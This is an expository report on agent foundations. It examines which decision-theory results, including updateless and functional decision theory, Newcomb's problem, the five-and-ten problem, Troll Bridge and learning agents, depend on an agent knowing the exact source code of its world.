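# Which Agent Foundations Results Depend on Knowing the Environment's Source Code

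## What it means for an agent to know its world

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised agents. An agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and the idealised ones usually have far more computing power than any real machine. The field draws on decision theory, game theory, mathematical logic and learning theory, and much of it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Most results in the field are theorems showing that an agent built in a certain way, in a certain kind of world, picks the best available action, cooperates with a rival, or lets its operators switch it off.

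A theorem about an agent has to specify what the agent knows. Many theorems assume the agent has the exact source code of its world, of the other agents in it, or of itself. Nobody has the source code of the physical world. Some proofs need this assumption, while others make it because exact, deterministic objects are easier to prove things about. Telling the two cases apart requires being careful about what "know" means.

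### The world, the others and oneself

An agent can know how its environment works without knowing anything about the other agents there. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016), the agents at first know how the environment responds to every action but don't know one another's policies. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history of observations and actions. Later, the paper treats the environment as unknown too. An agent that acts optimally by its own beliefs may then never learn to act well, because it avoids the risky actions that would have corrected those beliefs.

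Knowing other agents' code is a separate assumption from knowing the environment's. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) note in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that much earlier work on cooperation between similar agents assumed full transparency, meaning that each agent can read the others' source code or decision algorithm. Their own agents don't read any other agent's code and instead have beliefs about a whole universe that includes themselves, so they must predict their own actions as well as everything else.

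Of these things, an agent's own code is the easiest to provide. A programmer can use a standard trick called quining to write a program that reproduces its own text and then computes with it. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, describes a decision procedure that takes as inputs descriptions of the environment and of the agent's own algorithm. The environment is what agent foundations researchers often call a world program, which contains the agent's decision procedure and computes what happens and how good it is. An agent that has the full text of a world program therefore has the code of every agent in it. In this report, "known source code" means that the agent has the exact text of some program, whether the world's, another agent's or its own, and can reason about it.

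### Five grades of knowledge

Suppose a machine shows heads or tails each round, forever, and an agent may bet on each result before seeing it.

At the highest grade of knowledge, the agent has the machine's *exact program*, which produces heads on even rounds and tails on odd ones, so the agent wins every bet and has nothing to learn.

One grade down, the agent has *known probabilities*. The machine tosses a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, independently on each toss, and the agent knows this. It will lose some bets, but it can work out the expected return of any betting policy before the first toss, and watching the machine won't improve its estimate of the odds.

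An agent may instead know that the machine tosses a biased coin but not know the bias, and begin by treating all biases as equally likely. A learning agent's *hypothesis class* is the set of environments to which it gives any credence, here the set of possible biases, and its prior is the credences it starts with. After h heads in n tosses, the agent's probability for heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(n + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession. Seven heads in ten tosses give 0.667, and 700 in a thousand give 0.6996. If the machine does toss a biased coin, this probability converges to the true bias. A learning problem is *realizable* when the true environment is in the hypothesis class.

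A closely related term is *grain of truth*, which means a positive prior probability, however small, on the true environment. The essay *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives this definition for a countable set of hypotheses. The restriction matters a little because a prior spread evenly over a continuum of coin biases gives each single bias probability zero, whereas one spread evenly over whole-percentage biases gives each 1/101. If the agent's prior has a grain of truth and the agent keeps to one policy, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem on the merging of opinions guarantees that its predictions eventually match what happens under that policy. The agent can still be wrong about what would have happened under another.

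At the fourth grade, the agent can't justify any prior. It knows that the chance of heads is between 40% and 60% on every round and may drift within that range by a process it can't describe. So it keeps the set of all probability distributions that fit this knowledge, called a *credal set*, without weighting them. The assumption is that the true distribution is in the set. If a bet pays $1.10 for a correct call and costs $1 for a wrong one, someone sure that the coin is fair expects to gain five cents and accepts. An agent that judges each bet by the worst distribution in its set refuses, because whichever side it backs, its expected loss is 16 cents (0.4 × $1.10 − 0.6 × $1 = −$0.16).

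In the bottom grade, the truth lies outside everything the agent considers, and its prior is *misspecified*. How much this harms its forecasts varies widely. When the agent that uses Laplace's rule faces the alternating machine from the top grade, its forecast settles at one half. That is the best forecast any fixed bias can offer, though the agent never notices the simple alternating pattern. Another machine shows one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, doubling the length of the run each time. After the run of four heads, the agent has seen five heads in seven rounds and puts the chance of another at 6/9, just before eight tails in a row. Its forecast never settles and keeps swinging between roughly one third and two thirds, with each swing twice as long as the last.

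### The agent that is part of its world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey by two MIRI researchers, is the best-known statement of why real agents cannot reach the top grade. It contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside it. The game is a function from button presses to pixels, and he can hold all of it in his head. He can be unsure only about which game he is playing, and then he can hold every candidate in his head too. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence and is smaller than it. Because the world contains her, a fully detailed model of it would have to include a fully detailed model of Emmy, which would be as big as she is.

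This deprives Emmy of more than the exact program. Ordinary Bayesian learning starts with a set of complete candidate worlds and rules out those that conflict with observation. If an agent is too small to store even one correct candidate, it has no grain of truth, and guarantees that assume realizability no longer apply. AIXI, the standard ideal learner, avoids this problem only because it is uncomputable and so more powerful than any world it considers.

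In games the assumption can be inconsistent. Two players of rock-paper-scissors cannot each foresee the other's move and play to beat it, because two moves cannot beat each other. Game theorists avoid this by letting the players randomise, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that in the usual equilibrium analysis the players are simply told what the world looks like. If the players must instead all learn how the others behave, it is hard to find a reasonable prior that gives some credence to the others' true behaviour.

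The size argument has limits, because a program's text can be tiny compared with the record of what the program does. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and the starting conditions but be able to infer their consequences only very roughly. They call this logical uncertainty. For example, suppose a coin machine shows heads on round n exactly when the nth decimal digit of pi is even. An agent can know the whole rule and, with a minute to think, still have no idea what comes up on round 10³⁰.

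More time doesn't always help, since no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. Many proofs in agent foundations avoid this difficulty by assuming that the agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. The procedure of Soares and Fallenstein, for example, needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that answers such questions, to determine whether the proofs it searches for exist. They defend this by saying that they are defining a best choice, not offering a practical algorithm. That seems fair, but their agent has much more than source code.

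An agent can sometimes identify a program that it could not feasibly run on large inputs. A commenter on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* imagines a learner facing one of two functions on networks of points. One function returns the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to each other, and the other returns the size of the largest group with no links at all. Both take too much computation to run on large networks, but the learner can tell them apart with one query. If it submits a network of n points with every link present, the first function returns n and the second returns 1. The reply in the same discussion is that such cases are contrived, and that a hypothesis class that people can specify and a machine can feasibly learn is unlikely to contain an exact description of the real universe. That reply is convincing for the universe but less so for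 the small, closed problems that most theorems are about.

### What the author assumes

So far the question has been what the agent has in its head. The author of a theorem also knows things, and it is easy to credit the agent with them or to miss that the agent has them. Take two claims about the coin machine:

- For every program the machine might run, some agent wins every bet.
- Some agent, on every program in a large class, eventually bets well.

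The first claim is true but nearly trivial, because the agent can contain a copy of the program and use it to place bets. The second is a claim about learning. Both claims cover every program, so a theorem's generality is not evidence that its agent knows little. For example, a result about Soares and Fallenstein's procedure could cover every environment one can write down, and the agent would still receive the full source code of whichever environment it was in.

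Realizability can cause the opposite confusion, because a grain of truth is a relation between the agent's prior and the world. The author assumes this relation, and the agent may have no means of checking it. An agent that uses Laplace's rule does the same arithmetic whether the machine tosses a biased coin or runs through doubling streaks, so nothing inside the agent distinguishes the third grade from the fifth.

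Demski and Garrabrant attribute part of the difficulty of decision theory to the difference between specifying a decision problem and facing one. Whoever specifies the problem has already separated the agent from the rest of the world. They can substitute a different agent and see how it does, but the agent in the problem never observes how the world depends on its choice.

### Two puzzles and a theorem

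*Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced Newcomb's problem to philosophy. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take both. The contents are already fixed when the agent chooses, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in either case. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. One-boxers average more at any accuracy above 50.05%. Causal decision theorists take both boxes because they consider only what an act causes, while evidential decision theorists take one because they consider what the act indicates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* stipulates that the agent knows all these features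 of the problem. Nozick's agent has no access to the predictor's code, however, and trusts the predictor because of its track record.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without communicating. With the payoffs that Soares and Fallenstein use, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting gives a player one more whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 when they could have had 2. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) points out, this argument requires only that each player knows his own payoffs. The case for cooperating requires the players to know more, for instance that they are identical deterministic programs. Even then, many decision theorists conclude that one should defect, because if the other player cooperates with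 some fixed probability p, cooperating earns 2p and defecting 2p + 1. Soares and Fallenstein object that no such fixed p exists, because the same program can't give two different outputs, so either both players get 2 or both get 1.

Löb's theorem says that a sound system of arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for sentences P that it already proves. Martin Löb proved this in 1955, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* states it for Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The proof uses a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then P". Suppose the system proves that if P is provable, then P is true. It can also prove that if L is provable, then so is P, because it can combine L with the fact that L is provable. Together, these show that if L is provable, then P is true. This is what L asserts, so the system has proved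 L, and P follows. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces a guide to the theorem by Patrick LaVictoire, connects it with algorithms that consider their own output as part of the universe. If such an algorithm reasons by proof, it can encounter sentences about itself of the kind Löb's theorem covers.

### A test for each theorem

For each result, what does the agent know about its world, and which step of the proof uses that knowledge? How much of the result still holds if the agent has only probabilities over possible worlds, has to learn from experience, or knows only some features of its world?

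In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the players know that they run the same program. Their reasoning uses this fact in one step, to rule out the two outcomes in which their moves differ. Soares and Fallenstein also raise a variant in which the other player matches the agent's move only 80% of the time. An evidential reasoner still cooperates in this variant, because it expects 1.6 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. The two payoffs are equal at a match rate of 75%, and below that it defects. A causal reasoner defects at any match rate. If the agent must learn the rate from earlier rounds, its own past moves limit what it can learn, because a player who has always defected has no record of how the other responds to cooperation. If it can establish only that the rate is between 70% and 90%, the range includes the break-even point, and expected payoffs alone no longer determine which move is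 better.

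## Choosing by proof about a known world program

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a proposal for how a program should choose when its world may contain copies or predictions of that program. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) presented the original version, which covers many possible worlds and leaves one central component unspecified. Most of the theorems are about a simpler version in which the agent has the exact text of a single world program.

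Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, supplied that simpler version. The function agent() takes no input and returns a number that stands for an action. The function world() calls agent() and returns a utility, a number for how good the result is. The agent has the source code of both, so nothing is uncertain. It searches for formal proofs, up to a maximum length, of sentences of the form "if agent() = a, then world() = u". It then returns the a matched with the largest u it found.

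### The Newcomb program, line by line

Newcomb's problem makes a short world program. Action 1 is taking only the opaque box, and action 2 is taking both:

```
def world():
    if agent() == 1: opaque = 1000000
    else:            opaque = 0
    if agent() == 1: return opaque
    else:            return opaque + 1000
```

The first call to agent() is the prediction and the second is the actual choice. Both calls run the same deterministic function, so they return the same number.

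If agent() = 1, the first line of the function's body puts a million in the opaque box and the third returns it, so world() = 1,000,000. If agent() = 2, the second line leaves the box empty and the last line returns 0 + 1,000, so world() = 1,000. The agent has proved a payoff for each action, and it returns 1. Both proofs use the text of world() at every step, first to find the calls and then to follow the assumed value through the branches, but neither uses the code of agent().

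The agent doesn't take both boxes, so the first half of the sentence it proved about two-boxing is false. An "if" sentence with a false first half is true whatever the second half says, so "If agent() = 2, then world() = 50 trillion" is also true. The method works only if the agent never proves a sentence like that, and Slepnev argues that it can't. If the agent could prove two different payoffs for one action, it could prove that it doesn't take that action. It could then prove an arbitrarily large payoff for the action, and would take the action to get it. The agent would then have proved a false statement from its axioms, that it doesn't take the action. So if the axioms are sound, and the search runs long enough to complete this reasoning, the agent proves only one payoff per action.

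A commenter on the post asked what the proofs add to the much simpler method of replacing every call to agent() with a constant, running the program once for each constant, and keeping the best. Slepnev admitted that for this program they add little. The proofs matter when the predictor is a separate piece of code. *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) replaces the first call with agent2(), a program that always returns the same value as agent() but may look nothing like it. Someone who substitutes constants only where agent() visibly occurs will treat the prediction as fixed and conclude, like a causal decision theorist, that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. A proof searcher that can prove agent2() = agent() will take one box.

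Nesov concludes that the agent should work out how the world depends on it from the two definitions, rather than being given that dependence in the problem. This is the most demanding use of the source code in the construction. In the example, Nesov stipulates that the agent knows the two programs agree, but no general procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they agree.

### The five-and-ten problem

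Suppose that a world pays 5 if the agent takes a five-dollar note and 10 if it takes a ten. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, shows how an agent that searches for proofs can end up with the five. This agent goes through possible payoffs in a fixed order, keeps the first one it can prove for each action, and then compares. The argument uses Peano Arithmetic:

1. Assume that arithmetic proves that the agent takes the five.
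2. Then arithmetic also proves that the agent doesn't take the ten. It follows that arithmetic proves "if the agent takes the ten, it gets 0", because the first half is false.
3. If the agent's search reaches this proof before the honest one, the agent records 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, and takes the five.
4. So if arithmetic proves that the agent takes the five, the agent does take it. Arithmetic can prove this whole conditional by examining the agent's code.
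5. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic then proves outright that the agent takes the five, and so it does.

Researchers call the proof in step 2 spurious because it is valid but doesn't show what the ten is worth. Steps 3 and 4 work only if the agent's search order is known, so the problem comes from the agent's knowledge of its own code. Slepnev's 2010 agent, which keeps searching and takes the largest payoff it finds, avoids the problem only if its limit on proof length is high enough to include the proofs that aren't spurious, and the world program doesn't specify what that limit should be.

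*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) describes an agent that fails this way. The agent receives a proof from a helper program, checks it, and follows its recommendation if it is valid. The helper looks for a proof of the sentence X, "action 1 yields 5, and any other action yields at most 5". If X is provable, the helper finds the proof and the agent takes action 1. That makes X true, since the agent takes no other action. Löb's theorem turns this conditional into a proof of X, so the agent takes 5 when it could have had 10, even though its proof checker made no mistake. This could also happen by accident. If the world does a long calculation before paying out the 10, the proof that leads to the 10 gets longer while the spurious one stays about the same length, so a search that favours short proofs may find the spurious one first.

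The usual fix is a rule that Nesov proposed. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011), the agent first checks, for each action, whether its axioms prove that it won't take that action. If they do, it takes the action immediately. Slepnev calls this playing chicken with the universe. If the axioms are sound, no such proof exists, because the agent would take the action and make the proof's conclusion false.

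The chicken rule keeps the agent from proving a false payoff in Newcomb's problem. The text of world() gives a proof that one-boxing yields $1,000,000. If the axioms also proved that one-boxing yields $42, they would prove that the agent doesn't take one box, because the two payoffs conflict. The chicken rule would then make the agent take one box, so the axioms would have proved something false, which sound axioms can't do. The same reasoning applies to two-boxing, so the agent compares only the correct payoffs and takes one box. To be certain that no proof exists, it needs a halting oracle, the same imaginary device that Soares and Fallenstein's procedure uses.

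An agent of this kind has its full source code but can't prove what it is about to do. Benson-Tilsen finds it unappealing to cripple the agent's self-knowledge this way, and adds that an agent able to edit its own code might delete the chicken rule. But he also proves that, for the agents he studies, the only search order that guarantees the best result is to try the highest conceivable payoff first for every action. This order has the same effect as the chicken rule. The proof assumes that there are finitely many actions, that the payoff depends only on the action, and that the true payoffs are provable.

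### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019), which presents results by Sam Eisenstat, describes a problem that the chicken rule doesn't solve. An agent can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or take a slower route for 0. A troll blows up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the first version, the troll does this exactly when arithmetic is inconsistent. Hardly anyone believes that it is, so crossing should be safe, but the agent refuses to cross and is certain that the bridge would have exploded.

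Suppose arithmetic proves that crossing yields −10, but the agent crosses anyway. The agent can prove that the slower route yields 0, so it would cross only if it had also proved a better payoff for crossing. It has then proved two conflicting payoffs for an action it takes, so arithmetic is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10. Therefore, if arithmetic proves that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10. Arithmetic can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that crossing yields −10. The agent finds that proof and takes the slower route.

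An agent that acts only on proofs can partly be excused for refusing to cross, since it can't prove its own axioms consistent and so can't prove the bridge safe. Demski therefore gives a second version, in which the agent weighs probabilities. It assigns probability zero to anything its logic refutes, and its chicken rule makes it immediately take any action that has probability zero. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of this rule. Almost the same proof shows that the agent still won't cross, even if it would lose only 0.000001 utility in an explosion and gain 10 by crossing safely.

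Random exploration doesn't help if the troll also punishes exploratory crossings. An agent that learns probabilities for mathematical statements may cross many times, earning 10 each time, and then stop for good when it finds the proof. A typical reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards without proving anything, keeps crossing if it starts optimistic enough.

One commenter thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski replies that an agent working out what an option leads to shouldn't assume that whoever takes it is insane. A chess player who reasoned that way might reject a good move only because playing it would look insane, when it looks insane only because the player has rejected it. Demski's reply seems right, though he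 doesn't expect many real trolls. The more serious difficulty is that proof-based agents need the chicken rule to block spurious proofs, and every version of Troll Bridge relies on some form of that rule. Each version also involves inspecting the agent's own code.

### When is the best action guaranteed?

Modal UDT is a later form of the theory, written in provability logic, a formal language for statements about what arithmetic can prove. A computer can decide every question in this logic, so it can work out the agent's choice without an oracle. The agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks the actions in order and takes the first one that provably leads to that outcome. If it finds no proof, it takes a default action.

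An agent that starts its proof search with the best outcome doesn't need a separate chicken rule. If arithmetic proved that the agent doesn't take some action, it would also prove, vacuously, that taking that action leads to the best outcome. The agent would then either take the action, which is impossible if the axioms are sound, or stop sooner at another action that provably leads to the best outcome, which does no harm.

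*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) applies the same best-first search to a blackmail case. A researcher who can predict the agent from its source code has a computer virus that would cost each of them $150 million. The agent can stop the virus by paying $100 million, and the researcher will release it only if confident that the agent would pay. The search starts with the best outcome, in which the agent loses nothing. It finds no proof that paying leads to this outcome, but it does find a proof that refusing does, because the researcher's prediction runs the same algorithm and also ends in refusal. So the agent refuses, and the researcher never releases the virus.

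Fallenstein's optimality theorem applies to decision problems that are *provably extensional*, meaning that one can prove in arithmetic that the outcome depends only on which action the agent takes, not on how the agent arrives at it. For every such problem, there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT, with φ added to its axioms, gets the best outcome available to any agent.

In the original proof, φ is the true table of which action leads to which outcome. With this table among its axioms, the agent can prove that the best action leads to the best available outcome, so its search stops there at the latest. It can't stop sooner, at a better outcome, because it would then take the corresponding action and, since its axioms are true, get an outcome better than the best available, which is impossible.

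This agent has more than the source code of its world, because its axioms also include a table of the answers. A later refinement gives the agent much less help. It replaces the table with a statement that arithmetic is consistent, or that arithmetic together with that statement is consistent, and so on up to some finite level. Such a statement carries no information about any particular world, but the level needed varies from problem to problem, and the theorem doesn't give the agent a way to determine it.

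No single choice of axioms works for every extensional problem. For any decision theory, one can construct an "evil" problem that calculates what the theory would do, then gives the second-best outcome to any agent that does the same and the best outcome to any agent that does something else. The problem is extensional, and a simple agent that always takes the other action does better than the theory.

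Less can be guaranteed without extensionality. Suppose that in one world the outcome is good exactly when it is provable in arithmetic that the agent goes left, and in a second world exactly when it is provable that the agent goes right. An agent that always goes left succeeds in the first world, and one that always goes right succeeds in the second. No modal decision theory succeeds in both, even though it has the code of whichever world it is in. If one did, arithmetic could prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed to be impossible.

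Knowing another player's code can even cost an agent money. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev, a human and a UDT agent each write down a number from 0 to 10, and each receives their own number in dollars if the two add up to at most 10. The agent can simulate the human completely. The human has heard that UDT predicts very well, so they write 9 and trust the agent to foresee this. The agent foresees the 9, so it writes 1.

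### Dai's many worlds

Dai's original agent knows its own source code but may not know which program its universe is. It has a list of candidate programs P₁, P₂, … and a utility function over how they all run. When it receives an input, it considers each possible output Y. A component that Dai calls a "mathematical intuition" supplies a probability for every combination of ways the programs might run if the agent's output is Y. The agent returns the Y with the highest expected utility:

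Y* = the Y that maximises Σ P_Y(E₁, E₂, …) × U(E₁, E₂, …)

Here E₁ is a complete history of P₁ running, E₂ is one of P₂, and so on.

One of Dai's examples shows that the theory doesn't require a single known world. An urn contains five red and five white balls, and the agent must give a probability of red before each draw. The candidate worlds are the 10! = 3,628,800 orders in which the balls could be drawn. The agent gets the best average score over all these worlds by forecasting the share of red among the balls still in the urn, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. A Bayesian who updates on each draw would give the same forecasts, but Dai's agent never updates, which is why the theory is called updateless.

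Known probabilities over a known list of programs cause little trouble for the proof-based version either. One can write a larger program that runs every candidate and returns the weighted average of their payoffs, and the agent can then prove things about that program. Dai calls reasoning under mathematical uncertainty an open problem and assumes a subroutine, the mathematical intuition, that handles it. Proof search can serve as that subroutine only where the relevant consequences are provable, so the proof-based theorems cover a narrower case than the theory they formalise.

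It is also hard to define a good subroutine. A commenter on Slepnev's post considers a world that gives the agent 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for anything else. Suppose the subroutine assigns 99% probability to "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 1" and 99% to "if the agent takes action 2, it gets 5". The agent then takes action 2 and gets 5, which makes both sentences true, the first because the agent never takes action 1. So a subroutine can assign high probability only to true sentences and still leave the agent with 995 less than it could have had.

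*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* finds the same failure in agents that learn probabilities for mathematical statements. It considers making these agents try every action occasionally, as a counterpart of the chicken rule, but the troll punishes this kind of exploration. Research on versions of UDT that maximise expected utility continues. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which such agents keep their properties over time.

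### An uncertain predictor

Suppose that the agent in Newcomb's problem doesn't have the world's code. It gives credence q to a world in which the predictor runs the agent's own function, and 1 − q to a world in which someone filled the opaque box independently, with some probability r of putting in the million. The expected payoffs in dollars are:

| | Predictor runs the agent's function (credence q) | Independent filling (credence 1 − q) |
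|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000r |
| Take both | 1,000 | 1,000,000r + 1,000 |

In the first world one-boxing gains $999,000, and in the second it loses $1,000. The expected gain is 999,000q − 1,000(1 − q) = 1,000,000q − 1,000, so one-boxing is better if q exceeds 0.001, regardless of r. At q = 0.01 the expected gain is $9,000.

This threshold agrees with the 50.05% accuracy above which one-boxers average more than two-boxers. If the independent filler tosses a fair coin, the box matches the agent's choice with probability q + (1 − q)/2, which is 50.05% when q = 0.001.

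One-boxing therefore doesn't require an exact world program or near-certainty about the predictor. But to do the sum, the agent must be able to tell which parts of each program depend on its choice. In the second column, r is the same in both rows because the agent has already decided that its choice makes no difference to that box. In the first column, it has already recognised the predictor's program as its own function.

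Suppose the agent can't be sure of this, because the predictor's code is long and in an unfamiliar language, and it gives only 5% credence to the two functions being the same. If it treats the box's contents as independent of its choice when the functions differ, the relevant credence is 0.05q. At q = 0.01 this is 0.0005, which is below the threshold, so the agent takes both boxes. A predictor that has studied earlier versions of the agent is harder still to handle. It fits neither column, because it doesn't run the agent's function, but its prediction isn't independent of what that function returns.

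### The graph in functional decision theory

Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed at MIRI, takes this dependence as an input. The agent has a probability distribution and a graph whose arrows show what depends on what, with one node for the output of the agent's decision function. To evaluate an action, the agent sets that node to the action and follows the arrows. In Newcomb's problem, the arrows lead to both the prediction and the act, so the agent takes one box. The agent doesn't need its world's source code, and if it has a graph for each candidate world, the sum above applies directly. But the graph already contains the dependence that Nesov's agent had to work out from the code.

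Causal decision theory has a similar requirement. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that intervening on an action is undefined without a causal graph, and they assume that their agents receive an accurate model of the environment.

A graph of logical dependence is harder to draw than a causal graph. Soares and Fallenstein, discussing an earlier graph-based form of UDT, concede that nobody knows how to derive a logical graph from a detailed physical description of the world. Whoever draws it must recognise the agent's algorithm even when it is scrambled or written in another programming language. They must also find the right arrows for an opponent that copies the agent 80% of the time, and for one that uses a rough model of the agent without referring to its code.

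Some critics think there is no right graph to find. The philosopher William MacAskill argues that there is often no fact about which function a physical process computes. A foreign calculator, for example, might show a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. Whether the two compute the same function seems to depend on how people read the display. If a predictor's relation to the agent is equally open to interpretation, so is the theory's advice about the boxes.

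One reply is that causal graphs have a similar weakness. An agent's action isn't a basic part of physics either, so someone has to decide which transistors count as producing it. Soares and Fallenstein call both kinds of theory underspecified for this reason. This reply is fair, but it defends functional decision theory only against people who rely on causal graphs.

Proof-based UDT offers a better answer because it uses no graph. If a known world program contains a predictor with reversed signs, the program's text still determines what goes into the box, and a proof can follow that text whatever the predictor's function is called. But this answer requires the world program to be known.

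When the world is uncertain, a defender can say instead that the arrows describe the agent's beliefs about what follows from its choice, just as its probabilities describe its other beliefs. Two agents may then draw different graphs, and there need not be a fact about which function a calculator really computes. I think this is the most promising reply, but it makes the graph another name for Dai's mathematical intuition. Such beliefs can also be true and still lead the agent to the wrong action, as in the world that gives 1,000 for action 1.

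## Learning the facts that decision problems stipulate

To choose well in Newcomb's problem, an agent has to know how the contents of the box depend on its choice. It can read this from a world program or a graph that someone has drawn, but most agents have neither and must learn it. In the comments on *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden, 2019), Vanessa Kosoy, who works on learning theory for AI alignment, argued in August 2019 that decision theorists had gone wrong by ignoring this need to learn.

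According to Kosoy, decision theorists assume they can separate learning a model of the world from using it to make choices. They skip the learning, assume the model has a particular form, such as a causal graph, and then argue about how to choose. Kosoy objects that a type of model is meaningful only if it comes with an algorithm for learning models of that type. In Newcomb's problem, the agent assumes that the predictor behaves in a certain way, and a realistic agent must have learned this somehow.

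Demski agreed that the two problems belong together, but doubted that Kosoy's learners could handle all the cases that UDT was designed for. Another commenter, Chris Leong, defended separating them as an approximation. Leong compared this to calculus, which treats space as infinitely divisible and gives a useful formula for the volume of a sphere even if that assumption is false. This defence seems fair when the agent could have learned the stipulated facts, but it's weaker when no experience could have taught them.

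### Repeated Newcomb

A reinforcement learner needs no theory of the predictor. The simplest kind keeps a running average of what each action has earned, usually takes the action with the higher average, and sometimes tries the other. If it plays Newcomb's problem many times against a predictor that is right 99% of the time, one-boxing will have by far the higher average, so it learns to take one box. Kosoy expects any reinforcement learning algorithm to do the same because one-boxing earns more. An early experiment, *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), fits this. Unmodified learners in versions of Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma learned the action with the highest expected utility.

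This is slightly surprising, because such a learner resembles a causal reasoner. It treats its actions as having no causes of their own and considers only what follows from them. But it comes to believe that taking one box makes the money appear. That isn't the physical cause, but nothing the learner observes contradicts the belief.

Whether a learning agent one-boxes depends on what the predictor responds to. Suppose the predictor fills the box whenever the agent took one box in the previous round. Taking both boxes gains $1,000 now and loses $1,000,000 in the next round, so one-boxing is better for any agent that values the next round's money at more than a thousandth of this round's. Kosoy contrasts a predictor that learns from the agent's choices with one that analyses the agent's source code and ignores its choices. The code stays the same from round to round, so the box's contents never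 vary with the learner's choices. Two-boxing therefore earns $1,000 more every time, and Kosoy concludes that the learner will converge to it. A proof-based agent might find the connection between its choice and the contents in the predictor's code, but the learner can't find it in its own record.

Demski objected that if the encounters are far apart and the agent cares little about the future, it will take both boxes each time, even against a predictor that learns from its choices. Demski added that the agent would nevertheless prefer to be one that predictably takes one box. Kosoy replied that this agent values the immediate $1,000 more than what it would gain later, so it should take both. Demski then supposed that the agent and the predictor have each other's source code and time to think before the first round, so that even the first prediction is likely to be right. Kosoy asked how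 the agent would know that, and argued that if it had met many such predictors before, it would already have learned that one-boxing fills the box.

Kosoy eventually sketched a version in which a learner does well. The predictor simulates the agent in each round, and succeeds unless the agent runs programs that require too much computation for the predictor to simulate. Whether the agent is predictable therefore depends on its own actions, and it can observe their consequences. It can learn that if it avoids such programs and cooperates, the predictor cooperates too.

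### When rewards depend on the policy

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied learners whose rewards may depend directly on their policy, meaning the probabilities with which they choose, as well as on the action they take. One of their examples is a self-driving car that decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers can't tell which it has chosen, so they treat it the same way in both cases, and careful driving looks better. But once many such cars are on the road and known to be careful, other drivers start cutting in front of them. The daily random choices couldn't have revealed this, because other drivers respond to the policy and not to the day's choice.

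Newcomb's problem can work the same way. Let p be the probability that the agent takes one box, and suppose that the predictor knows p and fills the opaque box with probability p. In the version that Bell and colleagues use, a full opaque box is worth 10 and the transparent box 5. The average rewards are:

- one-boxing: 10p
- two-boxing: 10p + 5
- the policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

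The best policy is to take one box every time, which earns 10. But two-boxing looks better by 5 at every value of p. A learner that starts at p = 0.9 finds that one-boxing earns 9 and two-boxing 14, so it two-boxes more often. As p falls, both payoffs fall, and the learner ends up two-boxing every time and earning 5.

Bell and colleagues explain this with an idea from philosophical decision theory. They call a policy *strongly ratifiable* if every action it ever takes is a best action, given that the agent is following that policy. Value-based learners estimate the value of each action in each state. Bell and colleagues prove that if these estimates become accurate and the learner increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate, then any policy it converges to is strongly ratifiable. If the policy weren't, the learner would eventually estimate that some other action was better and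 move away from the policy. In their Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to take both boxes every time.

This is consistent with Kosoy. In most versions of the problem, the predictor forecasts the action itself with some fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise in a way the predictor fails to foresee. Bell and colleagues note that this is an ordinary learning problem, in which the reward depends only on the action. They consider their own version more realistic for AI, because a program can choose pseudo-randomly while anyone with its source code can calculate the probability of each choice. Kosoy also remarked that a predictor that responds to probabilities is harder to learn about.

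A learner that stops exploring may do better by accident. It no longer has accurate estimates for the actions it has given up, so the theorem guarantees only that the actions it still takes are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, including one that always one-boxes.

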